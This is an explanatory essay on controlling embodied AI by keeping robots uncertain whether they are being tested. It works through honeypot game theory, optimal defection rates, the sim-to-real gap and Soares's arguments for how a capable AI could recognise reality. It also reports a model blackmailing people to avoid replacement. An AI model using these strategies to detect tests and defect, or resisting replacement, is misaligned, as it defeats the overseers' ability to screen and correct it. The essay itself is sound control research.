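# Keeping robots uncertain whether their actions are real or simulated

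## What the proposal is and what it requires

One proposal for controlling AI systems that act in the physical world is to keep robots uncertain whether their surroundings are real. The idea is that if a robot cannot tell real work from a simulation or a test, turning against its operators will always look risky, because they may have set up the opportunity.

Suppose a warehouse robot on a night shift passes the cabinet that holds the emergency-stop circuit for all the robots in the building. The safety interlock, which should keep the cabinet door shut whenever robots are moving, is unlocked, and no one is in sight. Several explanations fit what the robot's cameras show. The warehouse may be a simulation, in which a computer generates the robot's sensor readings and responds to its actions with no physical effect. It may be a staged test, in which a real robot is in a real building, and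 the overseers opened the lock themselves and are recording with a hidden camera. Or it may be deployment, meaning real work with real effects, and a technician forgot to lock the cabinet.

Disabling the circuit would be defection, which means knowingly acting against the operators' interests for the agent's own ends. A honeypot is a test like this one, which gives the agent an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved to see whether it does. A robot with its own aims that could recognise honeypots would leave the cabinet alone in every test and open it at real work, so its test results would be useless. The same problem arises for any embodied agent, meaning an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot arm, humanoid, vehicle or drone. The warehouse is a realistic place to start. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an October 2026 announcement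 that the warehouse operator GXO Logistics and the robot maker Agility Robotics had expanded their partnership to speed up the deployment of humanoids in US operations.

### How a robot gets from simulation to hardware

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many current policies are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and describes the usual way to build such a model. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further to output movements. At each step, the policy takes in one or more camera images, an instruction in words and, for robots that handle objects, readings from the robot's own joints. It usually returns a short sequence of future movements.

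The training examples come mostly from demonstrations in which people steer real robots by remote control. Collecting these is slow and expensive, and one well-known model, π0, used about 10,000 hours of them. Developers therefore add video of people at work and, above all, simulation. Kadam and Parsa count 780,000 simulated motion sequences in the training data of NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 and 7.2 million in that of Qwen-VLA. Developers then adapt the policy to the particular robot and try it on hardware. *KnowDemo* (2026), for example, fine-tuned a ready-made policy for each task on simulated demonstrations alone, then ran 20 trials per task on a real robot. The policy completed between 50% and 70% of them, on tasks such as pushing a door and putting an object down before closing a drawer.

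Commercial developers also test in both settings. Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model on simulated benchmarks and on real robots. When it announced Gemini Robotics 2, the company said its safety tests measure whether the system refuses unsafe commands, asks for a human when it is unsure and stops when someone comes too close. These are tests of competence and caution, not honeypots.

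Policies behave differently on hardware than in simulation because real sensing and physics differ from their simulated versions. These differences are called the sim-to-real gap. In *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation*, Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026) measured the gap by generating 200 cube-pushing motions in a simulator and replaying the same commands on a real arm. The real path strayed from the simulated one by 0.93 cm on average. The largest deviation along each path averaged 3.30 cm and occurred while the arm was touching the cube. The likely cause is that the simulator did not model the cube's true mass or the table's friction, although some of the deviation may come from the real arm's controller.

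All 200 replayed motions still did what they were supposed to do, and this matters more for the proposal than the centimetres. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the gap between two environments from the gap in a policy's performance across them. They write the performance gap as

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|,$$

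where $J$ is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in each environment, with later rewards counting for less. Roboticists want this number to be small. They can get there with a policy that tolerates wrong friction, and Aljalbout and colleagues say outright that an exact copy of real dynamics is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. The proposal asks for something harder. It is no use that the robot performs equally well in both places if it can still notice which one it is in, and a great deal of successful robotics gives no evidence on that point.

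### Three ways to create doubt

Overseers can make simulations look real, but then every reading the robot gets from a simulated warehouse has to pass for a real one, down to the slip of a wheel on dust. They could use a conventional simulator, which calculates physics from equations, or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts or generates what an agent will sense next, given what it does. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a plan to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat, in the hope that the real world will look like one more simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan, but they say they have heard it from AI researchers, including some senior people at AI companies.

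Overseers can also stage tests in the real world. The floor, the motors and the light are then real, so there is no sim-to-real gap to hide. But the staging can still reveal the test if the robot notices an interlock that has never been open before, an aisle with oddly few workers, or an emergency-stop circuit that turns out to be a dummy. The circuit has to be a dummy, or otherwise harmless to disable, because it would be irresponsible to let a robot that might defect disable the real one. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics, want to work with physical test environments and real robots from the beginning. They concede that realistic physical tests are expensive and need substantial new methods and equipment.

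The remaining option is to make real work look like a test. Operators could pass the robot's camera images through a filter that gives them the smooth look of a rendered scene, or phrase ordinary orders the way a test script would. They then don't need to build a perfect imitation, but this degrades the senses that the robot needs for its work. Soares describes a much more invasive form in *distinguishing test from training*. The overseers falsify the results of any checks the system makes on its simulated surroundings, and they tell it that they do this. When the system reaches the real world and its checks come out as "real", it has grounds to distrust them.

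The robot doesn't need proof either way in any of these cases. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* points out that "is this a test?" may not even have a clear answer, since a tester and a genuine user can give an AI system the same task. The essay suggests that the system can estimate how much effort it would have taken to fake the situation, and consider whether any likely tester would go to that much trouble. A technician could stage an unlocked cabinet in a minute. Staging a year of deliveries, with lorries, customers and returns, would take far more effort, so the same robot might reasonably be unsure whether the cabinet was staged but sure that the deliveries were real.

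### The four conditions

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, turned the proposal into a game. An overseer puts an agent through a number of tests and then decides, on the results, whether to deploy it. In each test, and once more in deployment, the agent faces the same choice between the act the overseer wants and the act a misaligned agent would prefer. The agent forgets each round before the next begins. The set-up makes plain what the proposal needs:

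- The agent cannot tell the settings apart.
- It knows that tests occur.
- It cares about what follows from failing one.
- The overseers act on failures.

The agent must be unable to tell simulation from reality by memory as well as by perception. In the game, it has imperfect recall, meaning that it cannot remember earlier rounds and so cannot tell which round it is in. If it could count the rounds and knew that there were ten tests, it would behave in all ten and defect in the eleventh round.

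The robot must know that tests occur, because a robot that had never come across the idea of a simulation would assume the open cabinet was real. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows or can infer the structure of the game and is uncertain only about its own position in it. This requirement makes it harder to keep tests indistinguishable from real situations, because whatever the overseers disclose about their testing to create doubt also helps the agent work out what a test looks like. Soares adds that a system that knows its overseers are deceiving it has every reason to take countermeasures.

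The misaligned agent in the game cares about outcomes in the actual world and can bring them about only if it is deployed, so it can lose that chance by failing a test. Other kinds of agent would lose nothing they care about. Soares mentions in passing that training may penalise betrayal heavily and still produce a system that is indifferent to the penalty, in which case it makes no difference whether the system thinks it is still in training. A robot that cared only about the next few seconds would be just as hard to deter.

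Finally, people must be willing to withhold deployment from a robot that misbehaves in a test. This is their only possible response, because Chen and colleagues give the overseer no power to punish the agent or remove its options. Suppose a warehouse manager finds that a robot has tampered with the dummy circuit but, with parcels piling up, puts it back on shift on Monday. Any robot that learns of this has much less reason to worry that the next open cabinet is a test.

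Where the conditions hold, the game has two effects, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. Screening occurs when a misaligned agent takes the bad act during a test, as it sometimes will because it can't rule out that it is deployed, and so reveals its misalignment to the overseer. Disciplining is the restraint that the proposal promises: the agent sometimes takes the good act in deployment because it can't rule out that it is being tested.

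### What a body changes

Chen and colleagues wrote about AI systems in general, and their assumptions are fairly plausible for pure software, because an overseer can copy a program, reset it and feed it the same text twice. It is harder to keep a robot uncertain whether its actions are simulated. The humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026), a Unitree G1, has two cameras in its head and also senses the positions of its upper-body joints, the tilt of its torso and its height above the ground. If its foot slips in a simulation, the camera images and the torso tilt reading have to change together, in the right proportion.

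*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The G1's policy sets 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, using new observations for each segment, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that small errors tend to grow in such a loop, which presumably applies to an imitation's errors too. They also stress that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on small differences in pose or contact, and that physical harm is often irreversible. Overseers cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand, which limits what a staged test may put at risk.

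A robot's joints loosen with use, its parts fatigue, and its battery's voltage drops with load, temperature and age, which weakens the motors. Aljalbout and colleagues list these among the effects that simulators usually leave out. They also complicate efforts to make a robot forget its past. Most present policies have little memory to erase, since, according to Kadam and Parsa, they act on the current moment and keep almost nothing of the past (a few research systems can recall several minutes). But erasing memory does not undo wear, so a loose elbow joint would still give the robot some evidence that it has been at work for a while.

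Nobody has shown that today's robot policies scheme, meaning that they hide their own aims behind cooperative behaviour. A policy that sees only the present instant and plans a second or two ahead is unlikely to scheme. The concern is about more capable successors, and researchers are already connecting much stronger models to robot bodies. *LEASH* (2026) cites several 2026 studies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlling robots directly. In the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues that no factory bench test can predict what an internet-trained model will decide to do. Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to become sensitive to simulated tests, but the evidence for this forecast comes from language models, some of which react to signs of a test.

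Defenders of the proposal believe that a robot will not defect if it can never rule out that it is being tested. Opponents, including Soares, believe that a capable robot will recognise reality because no simulation can match it closely enough. Others would use simulations to learn what a robot is inclined to do, but would not rely on the robot's uncertainty to restrain it.

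## The case that doubt restrains a robot

Defenders of the proposal expect doubt to change a robot's behavior, not its goals. A robot that finds an unguarded chance to act against its operators has to weigh what it would gain if the chance is real against what it would lose if the operators staged it as a test. The operators can deter the robot without outwitting it or working out its goals if they make a test likely enough, and the loss from failing it large enough, that the chance isn't worth taking.

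### When defection pays

Suppose the robot at the open cabinet puts the probability of a test at $p$. If the cabinet is real, disabling the emergency-stop circuit is worth $G$ more to the robot than leaving it alone. If the cabinet is a test, the robot loses $L$, because the overseers take it out of service and it misses whatever it would have gained later. Defection pays only when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L,$$

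so the robot has reason to hold back once

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from misbehaving equals the loss from being caught in a test, the robot holds back once it thinks a test is more likely than not. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it holds back only when $p$, the probability of a test, is above 0.99. Doubt is therefore good at preventing petty misconduct. A robot that skips a tedious inspection saves a little battery and risks all its future work. But a robot with a chance to escape human control permanently might gain nearly everything it will ever want, and it can lose at most the modest future it had under supervision. Doubt is therefore least effective against misconduct with the largest gains, which is the main reason to worry about strategic robots.

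Under the same rule, rare honeypots can still deter, because $p$ is the share of tests among situations that look like this one, not among all the situations the robot meets. Suppose a fleet of robots passes cabinets 10,000 times in a year, and the cabinet is closed every time except for one that technicians left open by mistake and nine that overseers opened on purpose. Fewer than one in a thousand passes would be a test, but nine out of ten open cabinets would be staged, which is enough to deter any robot whose gain is less than nine times its loss.

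In general, the ratio of staged to genuine opportunities has to exceed $G/L$. Overseers can raise the ratio of staged to genuine opportunities by staging more tests or making fewer mistakes. If the technicians left a cabinet open every month, the same nine honeypots would bring $p$ to only 0.43. Overseers also have to count each kind of opportunity separately, since a hundred staged cabinets give a robot no reason to suspect that an unlocked loading dock is a test. All of this assumes that the robot knows roughly how often tests occur and cannot tell staged cabinets from genuine ones.

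### How tests work without punishment

The rule leaves open where the loss $L$ comes from. Chen and colleagues show that overseers don't have to inflict it. In their game, the overseer does not know whether the agent is aligned or misaligned, and only deployment has any effect on anyone's payoff:

| Outcome | Overseer and aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, good act | $V$ | $-1$ |
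| Deployment, bad act | $-1$ | $R$ |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |

Here $V > 0$ is the value of the good act to the overseer relative to the harm of the bad one, and $R > 0$ is how much the misaligned agent wants the bad act. This agent is a deliberately bad case, because it would rather stay in storage than do the job properly.

The overseer commits to a number of tests, $N$, and to a rule, such as deploying the agent only if it takes the good act every time. An aligned agent does so and gets the job. A misaligned agent that always takes the bad act never gets the job, so it ends with nothing. If it always takes the good act, it gets the job and then does it properly, which it likes even less. What it would like is to behave in every test and misbehave afterwards, but it cannot tell which round it is in. The only plan open to it is to defect at some rate $q$ in every round alike, for an expected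 payoff of

$$(1-q)^N\left[qR-(1-q)\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what deployment is then worth. Defecting more often makes deployment more rewarding and less likely. The best compromise is

$$q^* = 1-\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

For an agent with $R=1$ facing nine tests, this means defecting 55% of the time and having less than a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. An agent with $R=99$ has more to wait for, so it defects about 11% of the time and has a 35% chance of passing all nine. With 99 tests its chance of passing falls to 14%, and with 999 tests to about 2 in 100,000. The agent grows more cautious as the number of tests rises, but its defection rate never falls below $1/(R+1)$, because deployment would then be worth less to it than staying in storage. Each added test gives the overseer another chance to catch it,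 so with enough tests the screening becomes almost perfect. An aligned agent loses nothing from the tests, since it was going to take the good act anyway.

Overseers can also be lenient. If $R$ is greater than $1/V$, they do better in the model by deploying any agent whose share of good acts is high enough, and relying on the test standard to keep it behaving well. With many tests, they can get a misaligned agent with $R=9$ to act well almost 90% of the time, both in tests and in deployment. That might be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels lazily when it thinks no one is looking. It is hard to imagine accepting it for the emergency-stop circuit, where a night's work is worth so little compared with a serious injury that $V$ is close to zero. For acts that dangerous, the overseers' realistic aim is to screen out the misaligned robot.

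Chen and colleagues assume that the agent follows the plan that would look best before the first round. Forgetful agents do not always do this. In a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein posed in 1997, an absent-minded driver cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, and on reaching one he may want to abandon the plan he made before setting out. Some ways of forming beliefs and making choices avoid this inconsistency, and Chen and colleagues think a strategic agent would use one of them. A robot that reasoned in another way might defect at a different rate.

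### A small case worked through

Consider a milder agent that neither likes nor dislikes honest work and cares only about getting away with a bad act. It faces $N$ tests and one real task, all of which look alike, and defects at rate $q$ each time. It succeeds only if it passes every test and then defects at the real task, which happens with probability

$$q(1-q)^N.$$

This is greatest when $q=1/(N+1)$, so the agent's best plan is to defect about once in the whole series, guessing at the right moment.

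| Tests | Best rate of defection | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |

With no tests, this agent would defect for certain. Nine tests bring the risk below 4%, and 99 bring it below 0.4%, mostly because the agent defects less often when it faces more tests. For the same reason, about 37% of these agents pass every test, however many the overseers run. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that the agent is aligned, even when the tests greatly restrain it.

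An agent that would rather work honestly than not work at all is easier to handle. Chen and colleagues show that a finite number of tests can make it behave every time. If honest deployment is worth 1 to the agent and a successful bad act is worth 100, then 99 tests are enough. This agrees with the simple rule above, since the extra gain from defecting is 99, the loss from failing a test is 1, and with 99 tests for one real task the probability of a test is 0.99. The result also suggests that overseers should give a robot something to lose, because the more it gets from honest work, the fewer tests they need.

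The protection is much weaker when real tasks outnumber tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant planted security holes blindly in 1% of tasks, a clean test record would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that cannot tell tests from real use would plant them in only about one task in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of passing every test, so a clean record would lower the probability of misalignment only to about 27%. If it passed, it would then plant ten security holes on average in real use.

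A warehouse robot may work thousands of shifts, so it resembles the assistant with many real tasks more than the agent with one. If a robot defects with probability $q$ on each task and must pass $N$ tests before it does $M$ real tasks, the expected number of defections that do real harm is $Mq(1-q)^N$. With 99 tests, the agent's best choice of $q$ gives 0.0037 for one real task and 3.7 for 1,000, so a single round of tests before deployment cannot restrain a robot for years.

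Overseers could instead keep testing the robot while it works. Suppose they withdraw it the first time it defects in a test. If a share $p$ of its opportunities to defect are tests, and it keeps defecting occasionally, it will commit an average of $(1-p)/p$ real defections before they catch it, no matter how far apart it spaces them. That is ten if one opportunity in eleven is a test, and one if half of them are. Even one real defection could be disastrous if the robot disables an emergency stop, though it may be tolerable if the robot steals battery charge. The resources needed to run so many tests are a separate difficulty.

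All these figures also depend on the overseers recognising misbehaviour when they see it. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to the game, called pretending, in which the misaligned agent serves its own aims as well as it can without any risk of detection. The agent then always pretends or defects instead of complying sincerely, and no number of tests can distinguish pretending from compliance. For example, a robot that tightens every bolt slightly too little could pass any inspection that only checks whether the bolts are there. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their model, or others like it, as proof that a large enough test set can make the harm from a misaligned system arbitrarily small.

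### If the overseer makes no promise, or the robot has clues

Chen and colleagues also find that screening still works if the overseer has not promised to follow the announced rule, because the overseer would want to follow it anyway. An overseer who sees the bad act in a test knows the agent is misaligned and does not want to deploy it. After enough clean tests, the overseer has good reason to deploy the agent.

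The lenient rule works only if the overseer commits to it in advance. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the overseer would want to deploy it whatever the test results, and the agent would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the overseer can therefore do no better than deploying every aligned agent and no misaligned one.

This part of the theory is reassuring, but I would not lean on it too heavily in a warehouse.

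In the model, an aligned agent never makes a mistake, so one bad act proves misalignment. Real robots, however, bump into things by accident. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an aligned system may err, and that evaluators may attribute a misaligned system's harm to another cause. This gives a manager who wants the robot back in service an excuse to return it.

In another version of the game, the agent sees a sign in every round that may be quite informative about whether the round is real. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still becomes almost perfect with enough tests, provided that every sign the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. Deployment is worthless to the agent unless it defects after at least one of these signs. That sign will keep appearing in tests, so the overseer will eventually see the agent defect.

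Better clues make this slower. If 90% of tests look like tests to the robot, the overseers have to run ten on average to produce one that looks real, and if 99% do, they have to run a hundred. The number grows without limit as the robot gets better at recognizing tests.

The result fails if an agent in deployment sometimes sees conclusive proof that its situation is real, which Kovařík and colleagues call a smoking gun. An agent that expects to see one in deployment can treat its absence as evidence of a test and behave well until it sees one. It then passes every test, however many are run. In Chen and colleagues' version of this case, screening breaks down once the chance of seeing a smoking gun in deployment reaches $1/(R+1)$. This threshold is lower for agents that want the bad act more, falling from one in two at $R=1$ to one in a hundred at $R=99$.

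A few obvious tests do less damage than a single unmistakable sign that a round is real. If many tests are obvious but real work never contains a giveaway, a round without one is probably real, and an agent that expects no better opportunity may defect in it. But some of those rounds will be tests, so the agent still risks defecting in a test. Opponents of the proposal think that unmistakable signs of reality are plentiful.

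### Larger simulations

Some versions of the argument extend the doubt from single tests to the whole world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a plan in which an AI breaks out of one simulation and finds itself in a larger one. The plan relies on the AI remembering that it was wrong before. An agent that knew nothing else might reason that after $k$ false exits the next one is false with probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$, a standard estimate for an event that has happened every time so far. It would take 98 false exits for this probability to reach 0.99. But a capable agent would know more than the number of false exits, and could also compare the worlds with each other.

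Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems a belief, not just a doubt. He cites evidence that, among people with psychopathic traits, those who believe in an inescapable divine judge behave less antisocially. His "Simulation Theology" is meant to do the same for machines. It is modelled on robotics training, in which engineers run thousands of virtual robots at once, use their experience to train one shared network, and then put that network into a physical body. It holds that our universe is such a training run, in which a higher-level optimiser is training humanity. An AI that harmed people would spoil the run and risk being switched off with it. Keeping people in comfortable captivity would be no safer for the AI, because their identical lives would provide poor training data.

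The threatened loss is total, which would suit the decision rule well if the system believed the threat. But no overseer runs a test or collects results, so the doctrine could at best restrain a misaligned system and would never screen one out. Habdank concedes that an AI might feign belief, look for loopholes, or reject the doctrine in favour of a simpler explanation. He proposes four stages of trials measuring deception and resistance to shutdown, from fine-tuning existing language models to building the doctrine into their original training, but reports no results.

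*The Simulation Gambit*, an online essay by an independent researcher, claims that a superintelligent AI would talk itself into the same caution. Any civilisation able to release such a system would first run many simulations to test it, the argument goes, so the system should think it more likely that it is in one of those simulations than in the original world. The essay adds that several such systems could not safely conspire, because any of them might be a honeypot. It sets out the payoffs in a table:

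| | Other AI cooperates | Other AI defects | Other AI is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +10 | −5 | +10 |
| Defect | +15 | 0 | −∞ |

Defecting earns 5 points more in each of the first two columns of the table, so the essay is wrong to conclude that it is a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than the alternative. The argument depends entirely on the infinite loss in the last column, which outweighs any gain however unlikely a honeypot may be. If the loss were 100 points instead, defecting would be the better choice whenever the chance of a honeypot was below about 4%. Deletion is a bad outcome for an agent with plans, but it is hard to see why it should be infinitely bad. The essay also offers a weaker version, in which a non-trivial chance of a very large loss is enough, but that version brings back the threshold $G/(G+L)$ and the difficulty with large prizes.

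*The Simulation Gambit* offers predictions instead of experiments. It predicts that by 2027 leading models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned, and that more capable agents will defect less often in multi-agent experiments. It also acknowledges that an AI that probed for a long time and found no sign of a simulation might come to think it less likely that it is in one. None of these larger schemes has experimental support, so the case is stronger for the ordinary version, which has been tested.

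### A robot that doesn't mind failing

*The Simulation Gambit* assumes that an advanced AI will want to go on existing, and some language models have behaved as if they did. Kovařík and colleagues cite a report by the developer Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it believed that another model was about to replace it. This is some evidence for the assumption, since the model acted as though replacement mattered to it in an invented scenario. But it is also some evidence against the idea that doubt restrains an AI, since the possibility that the scenario was a test did not prevent the blackmail.

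Training might still produce the indifferent kind of system that Soares mentions. If $L$ is zero, the threshold $G/(G+L)$ equals 1, and only certainty that an opportunity is staged will restrain the robot. Defenders have a good reply: a robot with nothing to lose has no reason to hide, so it will misbehave at the first honeypot and the overseers will detect it. Screening therefore works on exactly the robots that discipline does not restrain, including short-sighted ones that never consider what happens after a test. The robot's first opportunity could still be a genuine one. With nine staged cabinets for every real one, in random order, that risk is one in ten, and the overseers can reduce it by holding the first tests before the robot starts work.

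A robot that cares about results but not about its own part in them is harder to restrain. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned agent may be harder to discipline if it expects the overseer to replace it after a failure with a different agent that has similar preferences. They leave the problem for further work. It arises naturally with robots because a whole fleet may run the same policy. If the overseers respond to a failed test by scrapping one machine and sending out another with identical software, the policy loses almost nothing. To penalize the policy, they have to withdraw it from every robot that runs it, which is far more expensive for the operator.

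### A robot that remembers

A capable robot would probably need to remember last week's shifts to do its job, so it would not have the imperfect recall that the game assumes, and it could count its tests. The obvious solution is to avoid setting a fixed number of tests.

Chen and colleagues analyse this case too. Suppose the overseer secretly picks a number of tests from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys the agent afterwards if it has behaved in all of them. A misaligned agent that hates honest work remembers everything, but it still doesn't know which round will be real. Waiting doesn't improve its chance of defecting in the real round, and while waiting, it might do the real job properly, thinking it was a test. Its best plan is therefore to defect immediately. The overseer catches it unless the number of tests was zero, which has a 1 in 100 chance.

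If the agent remembers earlier rounds, however, the scheme depends entirely on the overseer's promise to honour the draw. After 99 tests, the agent knows that the next round is real, and a misaligned one will certainly defect. It may have behaved perfectly until then, so the overseer learns nothing from its clean record. An overseer who was suspicious at the outset is still just as suspicious, and would rather call off the deployment than keep the promise. Chen and colleagues prove that when the agent has perfect recall, the number of tests has an upper limit and the overseer cannot commit, the overseer does no better with testing than by deciding on the original suspicion alone. This is the most serious form of the objection from memory, and it shows how much the original game depended on the agent's forgetting.

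There are two ways around it. One is to have no last round. If every round has the same small chance of being real, regardless of how many came before, the robot learns nothing by counting them. Chen and colleagues show that this can keep a misaligned agent behaving well all the time, even when it remembers every past round and the overseer has promised nothing, as long as the agent would rather work honestly than not at all. It does not work on an agent that hates honest work.

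The other is to copy the memory along with the robot's software. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that an overseer could let an agent run for a while with its memory intact, pause it, and start many copies from that point. Suppose the operators save the warehouse robot's complete state on Friday night. On Saturday they run 99 copies through simulated shifts in which the cabinet is open, while the original works in the building. All hundred remember the same two years of deliveries, and none can tell from memory whether it is the one with a body. Staged tests cannot achieve this, because a single physical robot takes them one after another and remembers each. The copies have to run in a simulation, and their simulated Saturday has to follow the real Friday without a break the robot could notice.

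## The case that reality cannot be imitated well enough

Nate Soares doubts that any overseer could move a sufficiently capable mind from a real Friday to a simulated Saturday without the mind noticing. He asks readers to put themselves in the machine's place by imagining that slow and individually rather dim aliens are running a copy of their mind through one simulated world after another. He then asks how they would tell when they had reached the world outside.

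Soares gives three answers of his own: the real world is larger, responds to the AI in ways nobody could fake, and has simpler laws. He warns that treating this list as complete would be suicidal, presumably because a smarter mind would think of more. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated the arguments in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Both versions are about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, with access to things like stock markets and physical experiments, and not about a robot that sorts parcels.

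### How a mind could recognise reality

The real world contains enough to explain where the AI came from, including the factories that made its chips, the people who wrote its training code and the evolution that produced those people. Nothing in the block-building game Minecraft, Soares's usual example, could have produced an AI or the programmers who put it there. An AI that asks how it came to exist will find no good answer inside a small simulation, so the first world it encounters that contains a good answer is probably real.

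Most games and simulated environments also involve much less computation than the AI that developers might place in them, while the real world contains far more than the AI needs to run. Soares thinks an AI could confirm this by experiment, for instance by observing moving fluids, which take a great deal of computation to simulate accurately but are found in any river.

Overseers can fake part of this with little data. An encyclopedia can describe chip factories and evolution in a few gigabytes, so a simulation could hold a full account of the AI's origins while being far too small to hold the origins themselves. The argument from size therefore works only for an AI that can check the account against something else. A reader of Soares's essay also objected that nobody can explain how the universe began, so by this standard people should conclude that they are simulated too. But Soares is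 comparing how well different worlds explain things like chips and programmers, and our universe does that much better than Minecraft, even if its own beginning is unexplained.

The argument from response is that the world's reaction to an AI's large-scale actions is very difficult to fake. Suppose an AI puts its full ability into a stock-market trade, and people make a billion trades in reaction over the next 24 hours. Overseers could easily generate a billion stupid trades. It would be much harder to generate the trades that intelligent people would make after a move none of them could have thought of, because the overseers would need to know how a whole market reacts to something cleverer than its members. However, an AI can get this evidence that its world is real only by first acting on a large scale.

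Soares's remaining argument is about the laws of nature. He suggests that Minecraft's source code is probably far more complicated than the laws of physics and is full of arbitrary choices, such as putting some of the game's signs in English. Somebody must have chosen rules like these, he argues, whereas a world with short, uniform laws could plausibly exist on its own. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast such a world with a video game that has an AI grafted onto it.

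Soares is least sure of this argument, and concedes that it may be confused metaphysics. He also accepts that someone, somewhere, may be simulating our physics. But if the same world exists both inside and outside simulations, he thinks the AI should ask what share of its world's existence is simulated, rather than whether it is in a simulation. If it decides that the share is small, it may not care about the simulated part. Imitation is also difficult because short laws can take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Builders with limited computers take shortcuts, and each shortcut adds an arbitrary rule, so a long list of rules is a good sign that a world was built this way. A builder with unlimited computing power would not leave this evidence.

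These arguments also have to be weighed against how many simulated minds there might be. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris lists several philosophers who think it somewhat probable that people already live in a simulation, including Nick Bostrom, who has put the probability at about 20%. Bostrom's core argument is that if simulated minds in a position like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, then we are probably simulated. What we see around us is evidence against this only if we would be more likely to see it outside a simulation than inside one. If it is 50 times more likely outside, but simulated minds are 1,000 times as numerous, the odds still favour a simulation by 20 to 1.

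A robot has firmer grounds for this reasoning than people do, because it may know that its developers run simulations, and roughly how many, while people can only guess whether anyone simulates worlds like theirs. In these terms, Soares's view is that for a superintelligence the details would favour reality so strongly that no feasible number of simulations could outweigh them.

### Would a successful deceiver need to deceive?

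Soares accepts that overseers could in principle deceive the AI by falsifying its checks. But they would have to do this for every question that might lead to the truth, including where the English signs came from, and keep doing it as the AI learned. A mind that combines ideas in new ways may work out a hidden fact from others that looked harmless. Soares concludes that people who understood a mind this thoroughly could use that knowledge to build one they did not need to fool. He calls the plan "alignment-complete", meaning that anyone who could carry it out could also give an AI the goals its makers intended.

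This doesn't strictly follow, because finding and overwriting a belief in a mind is a different skill from specifying what the mind should want. A surgeon who could remove a patient's memory of last week wouldn't necessarily know how to make him honest. Overseers might likewise learn to suppress a robot's thought "this warehouse is real" long before they could say what goals a good robot would have, or how to instil them.

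Readers of a short essay by Dunning K. debated a claim similar to Soares's. The essay warns AIs that the world outside their simulation may be another simulation. One commenter replied that a creator clever enough to keep a superintelligence uncertain about this could read its program and learn what it would do without running it. Others objected that a very capable creator need not be omniscient, and that proving an AI safe might be far harder than simulating a convincing world for it. They also cited Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The commenter answered that good programmers write only programs they can understand, so they never have to deal with every possible program. That is a reasonable answer for hand-written software, but developers train neural networks instead of writing them,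 and they learn what a network does largely by running it.

A weaker version of Soares's claim is more persuasive. If overseers could reliably find the belief "this is a test" inside a robot's policy, they could probably also find the plan "disable the circuit when it's real". Even if they had no idea how to build a better robot, they would know not to deploy this one, which is most of what they wanted to learn from a honeypot. Tools that can edit a robot's beliefs are therefore probably more useful for reading its intentions than for deceiving it.

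None of this applies to deception through the senses. A forger who understands banknotes can fool a shopkeeper without understanding his brain. Soares would presumably reply that a superintelligence would examine the banknote much more closely than any shopkeeper, so the forger would fail unless he could also tamper with the examination. *Achieving AI Alignment through Deliberate Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems*, an essay by a defender of the proposal, claims instead that a supervising AI could make a supervised one believe anything, either by changing its internal state or by faking its inputs, although it grants that understanding what an AI is thinking is not easy. How well faked inputs work must depend on how much the supervised AI can check.

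### Simulators beyond our universe

An AI that had recognized every human-made simulation as fake might still wonder whether the whole universe is a simulation run by someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might worry about this a little, but it could have the same worry without ever having been in a human-made simulation, so the operators' scheme isn't needed to produce it. They also argue that the worry gives the AI no reason to spare anyone, because nothing suggests that such simulators, or any older superintelligences elsewhere in our universe, care how it treats people.

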